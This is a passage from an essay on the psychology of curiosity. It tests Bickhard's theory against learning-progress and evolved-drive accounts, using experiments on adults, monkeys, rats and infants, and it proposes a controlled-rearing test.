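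Recent progress helps to predict what people choose, but this does not show that people generally seek it. On a normalised scale, the average weight on progress was only 0.08 in one group and 0.06 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64. Many players must have had negative weights, meaning that progress made a family less attractive to them. Players who followed progress learned more. About 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of players who mainly chose families where they often guessed wrong.

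Progress and expected success usually go together, which makes it hard to tell Bickhard's account from the learning-progress one. The accounts differ when someone expects to succeed without making progress, like a mathematician who has got nowhere for a week with a familiar kind of problem but still thinks she will solve it. Players preparing for the test may have been in this position with the random family, if they believed it had a rule. Before the free turns, all the players rated how learnable each family seemed, but the formula uses only their past results. Adding those ratings to the formula would be a good way to compare the two accounts.

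In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let participants move freely among environments that contained learnable but noisy sequences of events. People were more likely to stay where they were making more learning progress. When they left, they tended to choose environments where they expected more progress, and also ones that looked new.

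The preference for expected progress is close to what Bickhard needs to explain why an otter would leave a bank it has mastered for a new one. But the experiment shows only that adults have this preference, not that it follows from constant activity, learning and emotion. The attraction of a new appearance is harder for him to explain, because something that looks new may be too easy or too hard to learn from.

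People also try things they have little chance of mastering. In *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search* (2014), people who could choose freely among games gradually moved from easier to harder ones and often repeated a game, as if practising. But they also tended to try the hardest games, even when these were far beyond their skill. Bickhard could answer that a single attempt takes little effort and shows people what to expect. That is reasonable, but it means the first attempt does not depend on expecting to succeed.

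Studies of trivia questions support Bickhard more directly. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people are least curious when they have no idea of the answer or feel sure they know it, and most curious when they feel close to learning it. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) found that people were just as curious when they expected an answer to take more effort to get. If curiosity depended on how fast people expect to learn, they should be less curious about slower answers. Bickhard's account fits this result better because it concerns whether people expect to find out, not how soon. The comparison is loose, though, because working for a single answer is not much like gradually improving at a task.

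### Information that cannot be used

Lemurs, monkeys and apes all look for information about where food is hidden, according to *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions* (2025). Every explanation is consistent with animals seeking useful information like this, so testing whether they also seek useless information is a better way to distinguish between the explanations.

*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* reviews experiments in which monkeys, pigeons and people gave something up to find out early whether a reward was coming, although they could not affect the outcome. Suppose a monkey gets a drink on half of all trials, at random. It can wait to see what happens, or accept a slightly smaller drink in exchange for a signal that reveals the outcome at once. The monkey would always wait if it valued only information it could use.

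Learning progress does not explain the choice either. Once the monkey knows what the signals mean, seeing another one does not improve its predictions about later trials, since the chance of a drink is still one half. Bickhard can explain the choice, because the signal reliably ends the monkey's uncertainty, but he has to interpret "uncertainty" broadly. Before the signal, the monkey already knows that it should wait, but it cannot prepare for one outcome rather than the other. An evolved liking for information explains the choice more simply.

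On the instrumental account, the animals could be following a habit from ordinary life, where information is usually useful. Rentschler and Roberts's bandit agents learned to explore in this way, because exploring had led to reward in training. Such a habit could easily explain an animal's first few choices, but it is a weaker explanation if the animal still gives something up for the signals after long experience of being unable to use them.

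*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* adds that primates value new information through the same neural mechanisms as other rewards. This is good evidence that adult monkeys find information rewarding, but it doesn't show whether they are born with this preference or learn it, as Hull's animals learned to value a click that preceded food.

People sometimes refuse information that would end their uncertainty. Erdemli, Audrin and Sander (2025), in *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity*, point out that encyclopedias would be addictive if noticing a gap in one's knowledge were enough to arouse curiosity. They propose that people also have to judge the gap relevant and feel able to cope with what they might learn. If the gap is relevant but they do not feel able to cope, they become anxious and avoid the answer. Someone who suspects a spouse of an affair may want to learn the truth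 if they feel able to leave or repair the marriage, but may prefer not to know if they cannot afford a divorce.

This is close to Bickhard's distinction between positive and negative emotions, but the example is a problem for his theory. If proof of the affair is in an unopened letter, the person can expect to resolve the uncertainty within a minute and still leave the letter shut. Bickhard could reply that the answer would create a worse uncertainty about how to live with it. That is plausible, but the theory is harder to test if expected resolution has to cover everything that might follow from an answer.

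### Hunger and pain

According to Bickhard, hunger or pain displaces exploration when dealing with it takes all of the nervous system's resources. Montgomery's results with well-fed rats fit this claim. But Nissen's rats crossed an electrified grid to explore, so at least some pain does not stop exploration.

Bickhard can say that the shocks did not take up the rats' full resources, but he has no separate measure of those resources. Researchers could get one by measuring how much a given period without food disrupts another task the rat has learned. They could then predict how hungry the rat must be before it stops exploring. They would also have to offer it something new that could not lead to food, because a hungry rat has a practical reason to search.

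Even if exploration did fall as hunger rose, the result would fit almost every explanation. Strong hunger could outweigh an evolved drive to explore, and it could just as easily displace the idle activity Bickhard describes. A homeostatic agent that plans ahead should also explore more when it is nearly full. The result would count only against a theory that other needs don't affect curiosity, which few people hold.

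### What infants look at

Infants are a harder test for Bickhard's account. If curiosity depends on having learned which uncertainties resolve, infants should not be curious until they have had time to learn this, whereas an evolved drive could be present from birth.

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of scenes in which a screen kept rising to reveal either a toy or an empty space. The chance of seeing the toy differed between scenes, and each scene ended when the infant looked away for one second. The researchers used a statistical model to calculate the probability p of each event, given what the infant had already seen. They measured the event's complexity as −log₂ p, which is what the free-energy theory calls surprise, in bits.

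Infants were least likely to look away from events with a complexity of about 1.25 bits, or a probability of about 0.42. They looked away more often when an event was very predictable or very surprising. The effect was small. An event one standard deviation from the average complexity was about 1.05 times as likely to make an infant look away as an average event. In a second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes, this ratio was about 1.4 when the model accounted for the previous event.

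Bickhard would expect this pattern if predictable events leave nothing to resolve and very surprising ones seem unresolvable. Seeking learning progress or having an evolved liking for moderate surprise would also produce it. Kidd and colleagues add that it may come from basic properties of neural responses. The instrumental account explains the pattern least well, because infants can do very little with the knowledge that a toy is behind a screen.

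In *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, De Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025) tried to separate learning from surprise. Eight-month-olds watched a shape disappear from the middle of a screen and reappear in one of four places. In each sequence, it reappeared in the same place 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much each appearance would change an ideal learner's estimates of where the shape goes.

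Suppose the shape always appears at the top left. The learner starts by giving each place a probability of 25%. After the first appearance, it gives the top left 40% and the other places 20% each, an information gain of about 0.054 nats. The second appearance adds about 0.020 and the tenth less than 0.001, so the learner soon has almost nothing left to learn.

Infants looked longer when an appearance provided more information and when the sequence as a whole was less predictable, while surprise had no significant effect. This supports the idea that infants attend to what they can learn from, though some showed this tendency much more strongly than others. When 60 of the children took an intelligence test at three and a half, their scores were not related to this early tendency in the planned linear analysis. There was a relation in a more flexible analysis, mainly among the third of children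 who had responded most to information. De Boer and colleagues leave open how far infants are born with the tendency.

### Can the derivation explain curious infants?

Bickhard could reply that eight months is plenty of time to learn. In *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence*, Poli, Ghilardi and colleagues (2023) analysed 73 infants who did the same task, apparently drawn from the same pool of 90 as de Boer's sample. Early appearances in each sequence carried most of the information. As infants saw more sequences, their looking depended less and less on the information in the late appearances, even after the researchers allowed for fatigue. The infants watched only about seven sequences on average, or roughly four minutes.

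If infants can learn in minutes which events are not worth watching, they could learn a great deal in eight months about which uncertainties resolve. This experiment is weaker evidence that infants learn to look for uncertainties they can resolve, because they learned when to stop paying attention but did not come to give more weight to the early, informative events.

Another reply is that these infants did not need such an expectation. The researchers chose what to show, and the infants controlled only how long they watched. The results therefore fit the version of Bickhard's argument in which an animal habituates to what it has mastered and spends longer on what it is still learning. Even a newborn might be able to do that. An infant who crawls across a room to open an unfamiliar cupboard is doing more than that, because she has to go to the cupboard before it can hold her attention.

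Evidence from newborns would be more informative, but it is mixed. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (2025) reports that infants prefer face-like patterns at birth and even before it, so at least one preference needs little or no visual experience. But a preference for faces doesn't show that infants are drawn to the unknown. Newborns have also already learned some of the structure of their mother's language in the womb.

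A failure to find curiosity in newborns would not be conclusive either, because the result can depend on how looking is measured. Yeung, Denison and Johnson (2016, *Infants’ Looking to Surprising Events*) showed infants of 8 to 11 months a coloured ball drawn from a container in which none, half or all of the balls were that colour. The likelihood of the draw did not affect how long the infants looked at the whole scene, but it did affect how long they looked at particular parts of it.

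Other young animals also explore. According to *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, infant rats in a new maze run up and down the corridors and sniff in the corners, and bees make exploratory flights around the hive before they start to forage. The bees pose little problem for Bickhard, because an inherited routine could explain their flights without curiosity in his sense. The rats are a more serious problem, because they move through the maze rather than just keep looking at what is in front of them.

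Bickhard allows that evolution may have provided innate support for some basic ways of responding to uncertainty. If that support is only a tendency to pause and look at unfamiliar things when nothing seems dangerous, infants would then discover which uncertainties resolve, and curiosity could develop from there. But if evolution made unfamiliar things attractive, infants have a curiosity drive, and Bickhard's theory explains only how experience later directs it.

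Research on older children suggests that novelty is attractive in itself. Preschoolers try new options more often than adults do, and researchers have usually taken this as a sign of greater curiosity. *Perceptual Novelty Drives Early Exploration in a Bottom‐Up Manner* (2025) separated how new an option looked from how uncertain children were about it, and found that a new appearance alone increased exploration. The proposed explanation is that young children's attention is immature and new things capture it automatically. On this view, young children sometimes explore without expecting to resolve uncertainty and without responding to progress.

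Experience still changes what attracts children. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* (2026) cites several studies in which the maximum complexity that infants preferred in patterns increased with age. Bickhard and the learning-progress account both predict this, because what was once too difficult becomes learnable. Better eyesight could also explain part of this increase, since younger infants may not see all the detail in a complex picture.

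*The Infant and Toddler Curiosity Questionnaire* (2025) notes that studies of infant curiosity generally assume that infants are curious learners by definition. Such studies can show what infants attend to, but not whether they would have lacked curiosity if their experiences had been different. To test that, researchers could raise two groups of young animals in equally safe cages with the same objects. Pressing or pushing an object would always have the same effect for one group and random effects for the other. The researchers would then give both groups a new object.

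Bickhard's theory predicts that the second group would show less interest, because these animals have learned not to expect answers. If animals simply have a drive towards novelty, both groups should show equal interest, since the object is equally new to both. A difference between the groups would not prove Bickhard's theory, because disappointment might also weaken an innate drive. Equal interest would be strong evidence against the theory, provided the animals treated the new object as the same kind of thing as the old ones.
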